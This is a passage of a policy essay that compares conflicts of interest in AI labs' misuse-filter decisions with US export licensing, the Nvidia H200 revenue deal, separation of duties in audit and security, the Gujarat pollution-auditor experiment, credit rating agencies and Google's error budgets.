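The US Commerce Department is a closer parallel to an AI lab than the FDA is, because part of its job is to increase sales. Its International Trade Administration helps American companies find customers abroad, while its Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether they may export sensitive products. Until 1987 one agency within the department did both jobs. The two now have separate staff, but both answer to the secretary of commerce.

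The security bureau mostly deals with "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main legal authority, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports that could significantly strengthen another country's military. But the act also lists strengthening American industry among its aims. So an official who worries about lost sales is doing part of the job Congress set, much as a product manager is right to worry about false refusals.

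### One licence application

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell an overseas factory a precision machine tool that can make parts for cars or missiles. The Defense Department suspects that the factory supplies its country's missile programme, while Commerce officials think the factory could easily buy a similar tool from a German company.

President Clinton (1995), in *Administration of Export Controls*, set out how departments should settle such disagreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the current schedule:

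| Stage | Days allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | 9 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Review by other departments | 30 | State, Defense and Energy each recommend approval or denial |
| Operating Committee | 14 | The chair, a Commerce civil servant |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | Majority vote, with an assistant secretary of commerce in the chair |
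| Export Administration Review Board | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | Majority vote, with the secretary of commerce in the chair |
| President | 5 to appeal | The president |

The stages add up to 90 days, the limit for the government to either decide the case or send it to the president. Some delays don't count toward the limit, such as waiting for the company to answer a question.

Commerce officials chair all three bodies. The chair of the Operating Committee listens to the other departments but usually decides alone. The two higher bodies vote, and Commerce has one of the four votes. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, explains in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that a tie on the Advisory Committee leaves the chair's earlier decision in place. If the chair approves the machine tool and Commerce stands by that decision,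 Defense needs the votes of both State and Energy to win its first appeal.

Objecting also takes more work than agreeing. A department that wants to refuse a licence must give its reasons within 30 days and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, the bureau treats it as having no objection, so an overworked reviewer at the Defense Department could let the machine tool through by doing nothing.

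According to Kim, about 1% of applications have traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and departments have appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions. Out of 10,000 applications, that would be about 100 committee cases and five to ten appeals. This may be because the departments mostly agree, or because officials who disagree do not expect to win.

Kim argues that Commerce doesn't act as industry's advocate. She says the chair has a duty to be neutral and went against the Defense Department only when its recommendation lacked factual support or didn't meet the legal requirements for a denial. Kim is defending her own decisions, and Congress has shown some doubts. A section of the 2018 act, reproduced by International Trade Compliance Update, required the president to review whether the process served national security. In 2021 some members of Congress proposed an amendment that, by Kim's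 account, would have let any one department dominate, but it failed.

Kim also gives a good reason for including the department that cares about sales. If a foreign rival sells an equivalent product, refusing a licence costs the American company a sale and hardly affects the buyer. This is the AI labs' marginal-risk argument, and Commerce probably knows more than the Defense Department about what competitors sell. In the machine-tool case, though, three other departments can dispute the argument and have a right to appeal.

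### Satellites under two departments

The US government has repeatedly moved the licensing of communications satellite exports between the Commerce Department and the State Department, which licenses arms exports and has less responsibility for trade. Comparing these periods should help show how much it matters which department issues the licenses.

The Commerce Department already licensed exports of some satellites when President Clinton transferred licensing of the rest from the State Department in 1996. As a precaution, he made an exception to the Operating Committee's usual procedure. The committee decides satellite cases by majority vote, so its chair can't approve one alone.

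The transfer soon became controversial. Chinese rockets carrying American-made satellites had failed in 1995 and 1996, and engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped work out why. Satellite launchers and long-range missiles share much of their technology. In 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that the companies had, without the required licences, given China know-how that could make its missiles more reliable. Congress had already voted to return control of satellite exports to State, which took over that March. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

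However, Hughes and Loral had both shared their findings before the 1996 transfer took effect, so the transfer can't have caused the leaks. The Hughes case is still relevant because Commerce already licensed its satellite, and a Commerce official had cleared the company's findings for release without consulting the Defense Department. Loral sent its report without applying to State for permission, so a stricter licensor would have had no application to refuse.

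Experts also disagree about how much damage the leaks did. Scholars at Stanford argued in 1999 that the Cox committee had not shown that the companies' help improved any Chinese missile. In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that most communications satellites could return to Commerce Department control without harming national security.

Satellite companies complained that licensing became much slower under State. They sometimes needed permission for technical discussions with a foreign customer or insurer. For most of this period, State had no equivalent of Commerce's 90-day schedule. GAO found that the median processing time for all of State's arms-export cases roughly doubled in the mid-2000s, to nearly four weeks.

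American manufacturers also lost market share to foreign ones. Estimates depend on what they count, but a widely quoted one puts the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83% before 1999 and about 50% by 2008. The industry blamed the change in licensing, but demand for satellites fell sharply in the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers were also becoming stronger. The clearest sign that export rules contributed is that a European company, now called Thales Alenia Space, marketed a satellite as free of US-controlled parts. Customers could launch it cheaply on a Chinese rocket without US approval.

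Even this doesn't show that the choice of department mattered. When Congress changed the licensing department in 1999, it also made satellites subject to the same regulations as weapons. Satellite makers might have lost the same customers if Commerce had enforced those regulations.

From 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department but let other agencies keep some of the controls. Congress kept a ban on exporting them to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, an exporter must get the Defense Department to approve a plan for protecting technology at the launch, and the National Security Agency to approve a similar plan for encryption. The Defense Department also monitors all launch activities. Time spent on these steps doesn't count towards the 90-day licensing deadline, so the deadline can't cut the security checks short. Market share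 since 2014 is a poor measure of the move's effect, because companies such as SpaceX now build thousands of satellites for their own use.

### A share of the revenue from chips

The 2018 act bans any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. This should stop Commerce from charging for approvals, though it might gain from approving a sale in other ways.

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling the H20, one of its less powerful AI chips, to China. It reversed course after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200, this time for 25%. A year later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive during the negotiations, told members of Congress that he had suggested 15% after Trump asked for 50%, and that Trump then decided on 25% (Cameron,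 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

The government collects this money as an import tariff, although the chips are for export. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that factories in Taiwan make the chips and exporters have to bring them to the United States for testing before sending them to China. The 25% tariff applies when the chips enter the United States, but chips that stay there for most ordinary uses are exempt.

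Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing policy the next day. The bureau had by default refused to license exports of chips like the H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges each application individually if the exporter meets certain conditions.

Critics object that the government now earns money when it approves a sale and nothing when it refuses one. This could lead officials to accept more risk. Suppose they think that approving a safe order would benefit the country by $10 million and approving a dangerous one would cost it $500 million. They should refuse any order with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If each approval also brings in $25 million, the threshold rises to about 7%. But much of that $25 million may just move from Nvidia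 to the Treasury, which would leave the country hardly richer.

The licensing staff don't receive this money, so any pressure to approve sales would have to come from their superiors. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. These anonymous accounts don't show that revenue was the reason. Kessler may have believed in the policy or been carrying out the president's wishes. But a department that objected would have had little to gain from appealing all the way up, since Trump, who had approved the chip and negotiated the government's share,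 would make the final decision.

### The government's defence

Trump defended the 2025 deal by calling the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune (2025). The H200 is more powerful but also a generation behind Nvidia's main chips. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Trump openly counted the money in favour of the policy. His reasons, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, included a benefit to "American taxpayers".

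The bureau also points to the conditions it places on sales. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and it can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale. This last rule is sensible, but like Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers, it is stricter for the people who check than for those who make the decision.

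The approval figures give some support to both sides. By May, the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to records a House committee released in November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). That is about a quarter, and a licensor that cared only about revenue would presumably have approved more. But the bureau might have approved almost none under its old policy, and companies may ask for more than they expect to get. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list of such companies only after the bureau had approved their licences.

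The legal defence is that an import tariff is neither a licence fee nor an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. The Congressional Research Service finds arguments on both sides. The tariff might also apply to some chips for American use, and manufacturers could avoid it by making them in the United States. But chips bound for China might never enter the country if the bureau didn't require testing there. Thea Kendler, a former head of export administration at Commerce, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority for the earlier 15% deal was "murky".

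Courts may never settle the question. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to challenge the payments, because if they won, the government could refuse their licences. Lawfare argues that others could sue, including rival chipmakers and American AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers.

A charge on risky exports could be reasonable if it made sellers pay for the risk they create. The rate would then depend on an estimate of that risk, but Huang describes haggling over a percentage. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports a broader worry among some former officials. They say the United States used to refuse when China tried to bargain over security controls, and that trading the controls for revenue or concessions makes that position harder to maintain.

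### The position in late 2026

The US government has received far less than the approvals might suggest, because few of the chips have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far were a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese government withheld its own permission, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

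The bureau has also tightened some rules. In May it confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), officials disputed that the rules had ever had a gap. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November, days after Huang resigned, the bureau extended licensing to chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict one such business, Megaspeed in Singapore. After the new rule, he said no further restrictions were necessary.

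In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Trump has said he considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia. The government would then part-own a company whose exports it licenses, and could gain from approving them even if a court struck down the tariff.

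### An official who can refuse to sign

American export law also gives one person inside the exporting company the power to say no. When a company applies to the State Department to sell weapons or other military equipment abroad, an "empowered official" at the company has to sign the application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), this official can inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, verify that it is legal and that the application is accurate, and refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". This means the company can't punish a refusal. The rule doesn't cover the H200, because Commerce licenses it under different regulations.

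For example, a sales director might need a licence quickly to win a $40 million radar order. The empowered official notices that the buyer has no one trained to operate the radar and suspects that it will resell the equipment. She can ask for the contract and related emails, and withhold her signature until she gets a convincing explanation. The sales director can complain to the chief executive, but he can't submit the application without her signature.

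Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar power, but only under a voluntary policy. The empowered official's refusal has legal force because exporting military equipment without a licence can be a crime. The official also has to understand the penalties for breaking the rules, and may have a personal reason to be careful. An AI lab could promise its safety officer the same protection from retaliation, but it could not give the officer's refusal the same legal force.

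The empowered official usually has an easier judgement to make than a lab's safety officer. The official checks whether the sale is legal and the application accurate, and the government then decides whether the export is wise. The safety officer may have to decide how dangerous a model is when experts disagree, without a regulator to review the decision before release. Opposing a chief executive over an uncertain forecast is harder than doing so over a false statement on a form.

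The protection has weaknesses too. The company chooses and pays the official, who must have some authority over policy or management. The rule doesn't exclude people with sales responsibilities. If a company has several empowered officials and one refuses an application, a manager might take it to another. An official who misses a promotion two years after a refusal would struggle to prove that the two were connected.

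Companies don't have to report refusals that stop a sale, so it is hard to establish how often these officials refuse. Court cases occasionally show people in similar jobs objecting. In 2006 the export control officer at the University of Tennessee warned John Reece Roth, a physicist working on drone technology for the US Air Force, that export rules covered his research. He took project documents to China anyway, and a jury convicted him in 2008. The officer's warning made it hard for him to claim he hadn't known the rules.

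Large manufacturers have also broken the arms-export rules despite having empowered officials. In 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million and RTX, another aerospace company, $200 million to settle alleged violations. Both settlements required an outside compliance officer for at least two years, evidently because the State Department wanted someone from outside to oversee the corrective measures. The settlements don't show that the companies' own officials had stayed silent, since managers may have acted without asking them.

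An AI lab that gave its safety officer a similar right could publish the number of refusals each year and the number that managers later overturned or avoided. A count of zero could mean either that every proposal was sound or that the officer was afraid to object.

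## Separation of duties in audit and security engineering

An arms exporter can apply for a licence only if a manager wants the sale and an empowered official signs the application. Accountants and security engineers divide tasks in a similar way to protect money and computer systems, and their experience shows when involving a second person helps and when it is little more than a formality.

### Two keys

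Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes the principle of separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, lie or betrayal is enough to open it. Banks use two keys for safe-deposit boxes, and a nuclear weapon fires only if two people both give the correct command.

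Accountants traditionally separate four duties: authorising a payment, holding the money, recording the payment, and reconciling the records with what the company has. A cashier who also keeps the books can take $9,000 and record it as a payment to a supplier. If a colleague keeps the books, she will ask for an authorised invoice before making the entry. If another colleague compares the books with the bank statement each month, he will also notice a missing entry.

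In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, turned accounting controls into a model for business software. Under the Clark-Wilson model, staff can change important data only through approved programs, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. The company also checks its data against the physical world. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that someone can count the stock in a warehouse or the cash in a safe and compare the total with the computer's figures. Clark and Wilson accepted that colluding employees could defeat the system, and suggested assigning people to tasks at random so that conspirators couldn't rely on being assigned together.

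Separation of duties is now a standard requirement. Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, requires organisations to document which duties need separating and to set system access to match. Organisations make most of those choices themselves, but the control specifies that the people who control access should not also run the audit functions. Otherwise someone could give herself access and then delete the evidence. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state rule based on the catalogue, lists development, testing and administration as jobs for different people.

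NIST's stated aim for separation of duties is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". A product manager who wants a looser misuse limit is usually not malevolent, and a colleague with the same incentives can agree without colluding. Requiring two people's approval protects well against theft, but it is less clear how well it protects against an opinion they both hold.

### A code release with a second approver

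Many software companies won't release a change until someone other than its author has approved it. Suppose an AI lab treats the cut-off on its biology filter as part of its code, and an engineer on the product team wants to raise it from 1.5 to 2.27, as the biased owner did in the earlier worked example. A careful process might go like this:

1. The engineer submits the change with her reasons. The system records her name and won't accept her own approval.
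2. An automated test runs the new filter on a fixed set of harmless and harmful requests and reports both error rates.
3. A reviewer from an authorised list reads the change and the results, and approves or rejects it.
4. If the engineer edits anything after that, the approval lapses.
5. The release system checks that the approval matches this exact version, and then puts it into use. Nobody can change the live filter in any other way.
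6. The system records each step in a log that neither the engineer nor the reviewer can alter.

Without the fourth step, she could get approval for a cut-off of 1.6 and then change it to 2.27. The fifth step follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should check every access, not just the usual ones. A lab might leave a gap by letting sales staff switch off a filter for one customer without a code release, or by letting the product manager control the list of authorised reviewers, since she could add someone who always approves changes.

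An emergency procedure can also be a gap in the separation of duties, but a lab needs one because attacks can happen at any time. The procedure could let one person tighten a filter but require two to loosen it. Saltzer and Schroeder give a reason to treat the two changes differently. A mechanism that wrongly refuses access gets noticed quickly, while one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. They were writing about files on shared computers, but the same is true of a model's false refusals and harmful compliance.

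These steps prove that a second person approved the change, but not that the person thought about it or was free to say no.

### How much a second approver adds

Suppose each approver fails to stop a bad change with probability q, and let r be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both fail is:

q² + r × q(1 − q)

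One way to understand the formula is to imagine that the second approver copies the first in a fraction r of cases and judges for himself in the rest. Both then fail with probability r × q + (1 − r) × q², which is the same expression. With q at 5%, one approver working alone lets through 50 of every 1,000 bad changes. A second changes this as follows:

| Correlation, r | Both fail | Bad changes let through, per 1,000 | Share of the first approver's failures that the second catches |
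|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two approvers' mistakes nearly triples the failures. At 0.5, the second approver catches fewer than half of the first one's mistakes, and adding a third approver of the same kind would hardly help. If the second and third approvers both copied the first in the same half of cases, about 25 bad changes in 1,000 would still get through.

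Approvers' failures can be correlated because they trained together, read the same summary or answer to the same manager. A shared bonus for launching on time would have a similar effect, so a second signature under the same bonus plan may add little. Independence can matter more than skill. If one expert misses 5% of bad changes, adding a reviewer who has no stake in the launch and misses half of all bad changes would reduce the share that gets past both to 2.5%, provided their failures were independent. Slightly more would get through if the second reviewer were instead an expert who also misses 5% but whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the first expert's.

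Nobody has published a value of r for reviewers at an AI lab. A lab could estimate it by planting flawed changes and counting how often both approvers miss them. The estimate might be too low, because reviewers who judge ordinary bugs independently may still both approve a change that a launch depends on.

Adding a second approver can also make the first less careful, because each expects the other to catch mistakes. If each approver's chance of missing a bad change rises from 5% to 20%, two independent approvers let through 4% of bad changes, only slightly fewer than the 5% that one careful approver would. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they let through 12%. A second approver also increases false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 5% of good changes and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 10%.

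### Auditors after Enron

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is a standard example of the conflict of interest between auditing a client and selling it other services. In 2000 the firm earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, including consulting. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts could have lost the firm both fees.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients many other services, such as bookkeeping. The act requires a committee of independent directors to hire and oversee the auditor, so that managers can't dismiss one who asks awkward questions. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years. The act also created a nonprofit body that decides who can audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them.

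Other parts of the act concentrate responsibility. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify false ones.

The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm for decades. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

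The evidence on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's effects is mostly encouraging but weak. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in 2014 and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that researchers had not convincingly shown that the act was the cause. The cause is hard to isolate because the act applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, just after a series of scandals that would have made auditors more careful anyway.

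Some foreign governments kept American inspectors out, which let Phillip Lamoreaux compare auditors the inspectors could visit with those they could not. In 2016 he reported that the first group was more likely to disclose weaknesses in clients' controls and doubts about the clients' survival. This suggests that the prospect of an inspection changes what auditors report even when the client still pays, although countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways. Peter Iliev compared small companies on either side of the size limit for one of the act's most expensive requirements, a yearly report on internal controls. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the cost reduced their market value.

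### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

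Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a package of changes that lasted two years:

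- Random assignment: each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers picked for it by lot.
- Central payment: the auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Repeat checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

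The researchers also ordered repeat checks at some of the other plants, without warning the auditors, to see how honest the old system was. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat checks put 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

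The new arrangement reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and were more honest at the plants that had not chosen them, so the difference came mainly from the firms' incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported a suspicious number of smoke readings just below the limit.

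The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement was at the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took severe action in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest measurement only where they expected the regulator to act on it.

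Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the package contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, though they did not test it separately. They doubt that higher fees alone would have worked, since auditors could have kept the extra money and audited as before. They tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the checkers.

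Competing AI labs could copy much of this by paying outside testers from a common fund, having a third party assign the testers at random, and having a second organisation repeat a fifth of the tests without notice. Random assignment would be the hardest part, because few organisations can test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, and choosing randomly among two or three would achieve little.

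The remedy may also work less well for honest mistakes. An auditor who invents a reading knows he is lying, and a one-in-five chance of exposure gives him good reason to stop. The auditors in laboratory studies of bias, however, mostly seemed to believe their own slanted judgements. Paying for accuracy could still make such auditors more careful, but only if someone can establish the accurate answer.

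### Two groups inside one rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the seller of a new investment usually pays for its rating. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the agencies rated many collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank pools many loans and bonds and divides the income into layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can look very safe even if many of the loans are risky.

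That safety depends on correlation, just as it does with two approvers. A few independent defaults hardly affect the top tranche, but even the top tranche loses money if the loans default together. An analyst rating a CDO therefore has to assume how closely its loans are linked, and assuming a low correlation makes it easier to award the highest rating, AAA.

Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two groups inside one of the three leading agencies. The ratings group dealt with the banks that brought in the business and gave each new CDO its first rating. A surveillance group then took over and monitored the CDO's performance. Both groups used the same computer model, so differences in their results came from their inputs.

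The researchers examined 355 CDOs from 2002 to 2007 that the surveillance group had reviewed within 180 days of the first rating. The surveillance group was usually more pessimistic:

| Input or result | Surveillance group compared with ratings group |
|---|---|
| Correlation between loans | Higher for 59% of CDOs, lower for 39%; about 15% higher on average |
| Credit quality of the loans | At least one grade worse for 37% of CDOs, at least one grade better for 10% |
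| Expected losses in an AAA-level stress test | About 5% higher on average |

Changes in the CDOs between the two reports don't seem to fully explain the gap. A new CDO often hasn't bought all its loans when it gets its rating, and the market was getting worse in 2007, but the gap also appeared in CDOs that were already almost complete and in those from before 2007. Surveillance staff are unlikely to have had better resources, since people in the industry generally thought the ratings group had higher pay and more staff.

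The surveillance group's correlation estimates also turned out to be more accurate. The more it raised the ratings group's figure, the more likely the agency was to downgrade the CDO's AAA tranches later. This evidence is imperfect, because surveillance reports can themselves lead to downgrades. The surveillance group's lower estimates of credit quality, unlike its correlation estimates, did not predict downgrades once the researchers controlled for the other changes.

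Separating the groups produced better information, but Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency did not appear to act on it. By the surveillance group's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had an AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for that rating. Like the FDA's drug safety office in the Vioxx case, the surveillance group could measure the danger but not decide what to do about it.

Many CDOs also had ratings from two or more agencies, which should have given investors some protection. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. The agencies often disagreed about the underlying risks, yet both awarded AAA. A likely reason is that the stricter agency relaxed its judgement to match its competitor's and avoid losing the business.

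*Credit Rating Crisis 2009* reports an apparently opposite result. Tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, perhaps because banks had shopped around and used only the most generous agency. The two findings are based on different samples and outcomes, so both could be right. A bank that can choose its only agency will choose a lenient one, and agencies that compete for the same client may all become lenient. In Gujarat, random assignment and central payment removed both problems.

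### Google's error budgets

The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering describes a version of this conflict in running the company's websites. Product developers want to launch new features, while operations staff want nothing to break. Most outages follow some kind of change, so every launch puts the two groups' goals in conflict.

Google's answer was to agree in advance on an acceptable amount of failure. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that perfect reliability is the wrong target because pursuing it slows new features and costs a great deal, and a person on an unreliable phone connection can't distinguish it from slightly lower reliability. By the same reasoning, a lab that accepted no harmful compliance at all would have to refuse almost every request.

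Suppose the teams agree that a service should work 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, or about 40 minutes of complete failure in four weeks. A faulty release takes the service down for 30 minutes, which leaves about ten. Two weeks later, another faulty release causes a 15-minute outage, which exceeds the budget. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* then requires the team to halt all releases except urgent fixes until failures over the previous four weeks are back within the limit. The policy describes the halt as permission to concentrate on reliability, not as a punishment.

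According to notes on the chapter at vigor.nz, product managers set the target, and a monitoring system measures performance as a neutral third party. The rule for stopping is written in advance, like the rule for ending a clinical trial early, so nobody has to win an argument on launch day.

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* claims that an error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed, resolves the conflict between the development and SRE teams because both now want to use it to launch features as fast as possible. The budget is meant to make the teams' interests more alike, which would be dangerous if either team had to judge by itself whether the service was working, but is much safer when a machine counts the failures.

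A separate reliability team may not be necessary. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* argues that a software team can use an error budget on its own, provided that it and the product owner actually stop releasing new features when the service misses its target. These are practitioners' accounts, not controlled trials, so they can't show how often teams follow the rule when an important launch is pending.

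The rule also leaves room for judgement. In an example from Google Cloud, a single outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget, and background errors take the service over the limit. The policy, which openly favours fast development, still doesn't require a freeze if the reliability engineers judge that the cause is rare enough or that the team has dealt with it. Freezes can also create problems, because unreleased changes pile up and several of them are likely to break something when releases resume (Google Cloud, 2018).

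An AI lab could write a similar rule for a filter. The product and safety teams might agree that if more than 8% of a standard set of attacks get through, nobody may loosen the filter or expand access to the model until the figure falls. The refusal budget for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers capped false refusals, while this rule would cap missed attacks. A test of 200 independent attacks would easily detect a large change, since a filter with the neutral cut-off from the worked example would miss about 13 and one with the looser cut-off would miss about 46.

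But the test would only cover known attacks, whereas a monitoring system can count nearly every failed request to a website. A failure budget also makes less sense for catastrophic harm. A team with 20 minutes of permitted downtime left can reasonably take a risk with its next release, but nobody would want it to treat some amount of help with biological weapons as permitted.

### Transactions and judgements

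The cases differ in which tasks moved to someone else, and in how easily an outsider could check the result:

| Case | What someone else does | What stays where it was | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code release | Approves the change | Both people may share a manager and a bonus | Run the tests again |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Independent directors choose the auditor; a new body inspects audits | The company pays | Inspect the audit files |
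| Gujarat | Researchers choose and pay the auditor; colleges repeat some readings | The regulator sets limits and penalties | Measure the pollution again within weeks |
| Rating agency | A separate group monitors CDOs after the first rating | The agency decides whether to act | Wait years for defaults |
| Error budget | A monitoring system counts failures | Product managers set the target | Count failed requests |

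Separation seems to work best where a second person can repeat the first one's work and get nearly the same answer. An accountant can recount the cash, and an engineering college can take another sample from the same pipe. By contrast, a rating of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) was a forecast, so a bad one could go unnoticed for years, and once it was noticed, the rating agency could still blame the economy.

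A refusal threshold depends on both checkable facts and judgements. An inspector can check which version of a filter is running, who approved it and how many requests from a fixed set it refuses. These facts are close to transactions, and repeat checks like those in Gujarat should catch a lab that misreports them. The inspector can't check in the same way how much damage a harmful answer would do, how many attackers are trying, or how much help they could get elsewhere. These are judgements, and they largely determine where the threshold should be.

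Nobody asked the auditors in Gujarat whether the legal limit for smoke was right. If someone had, paying the auditors centrally might have made their opinions less favourable to the factories, but repeating the measurements could not have shown who was right. A second approval of this kind of judgement is useful only if the person giving it has different incentives and, ideally, different information.

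Even measured results can depend on judgement. OpenAI and SecureBio reported different rates of false refusals for GPT-6 Astra in biology, at least partly because they chose different requests. If a lab let its product team choose the requests, the result could be flattering even with independent testers and honest repeat checks.

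## The case for a single owner

If a lab stops its product team from choosing the test requests, someone who knows the model less well has to choose them. This is one of several good reasons to keep the same people responsible for both usefulness and misuse limits.

### What the builders know

The people who trained a model know where its filters are fragile and which test scores are probably flukes. A reviewer in another department has to learn this from documents the training team wrote, and her approval adds little if she can't.

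*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. Either can spend effort finding out what the possible projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse.

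Suppose a safety reviewer must approve every launch. She works out the risks herself 20% of the time, while the product team does so 90% of the time. She makes the actual decision in 20% of cases. The team makes it in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), although she signs the approval. In the remaining 8%, neither has worked out the risks, so nothing launches.

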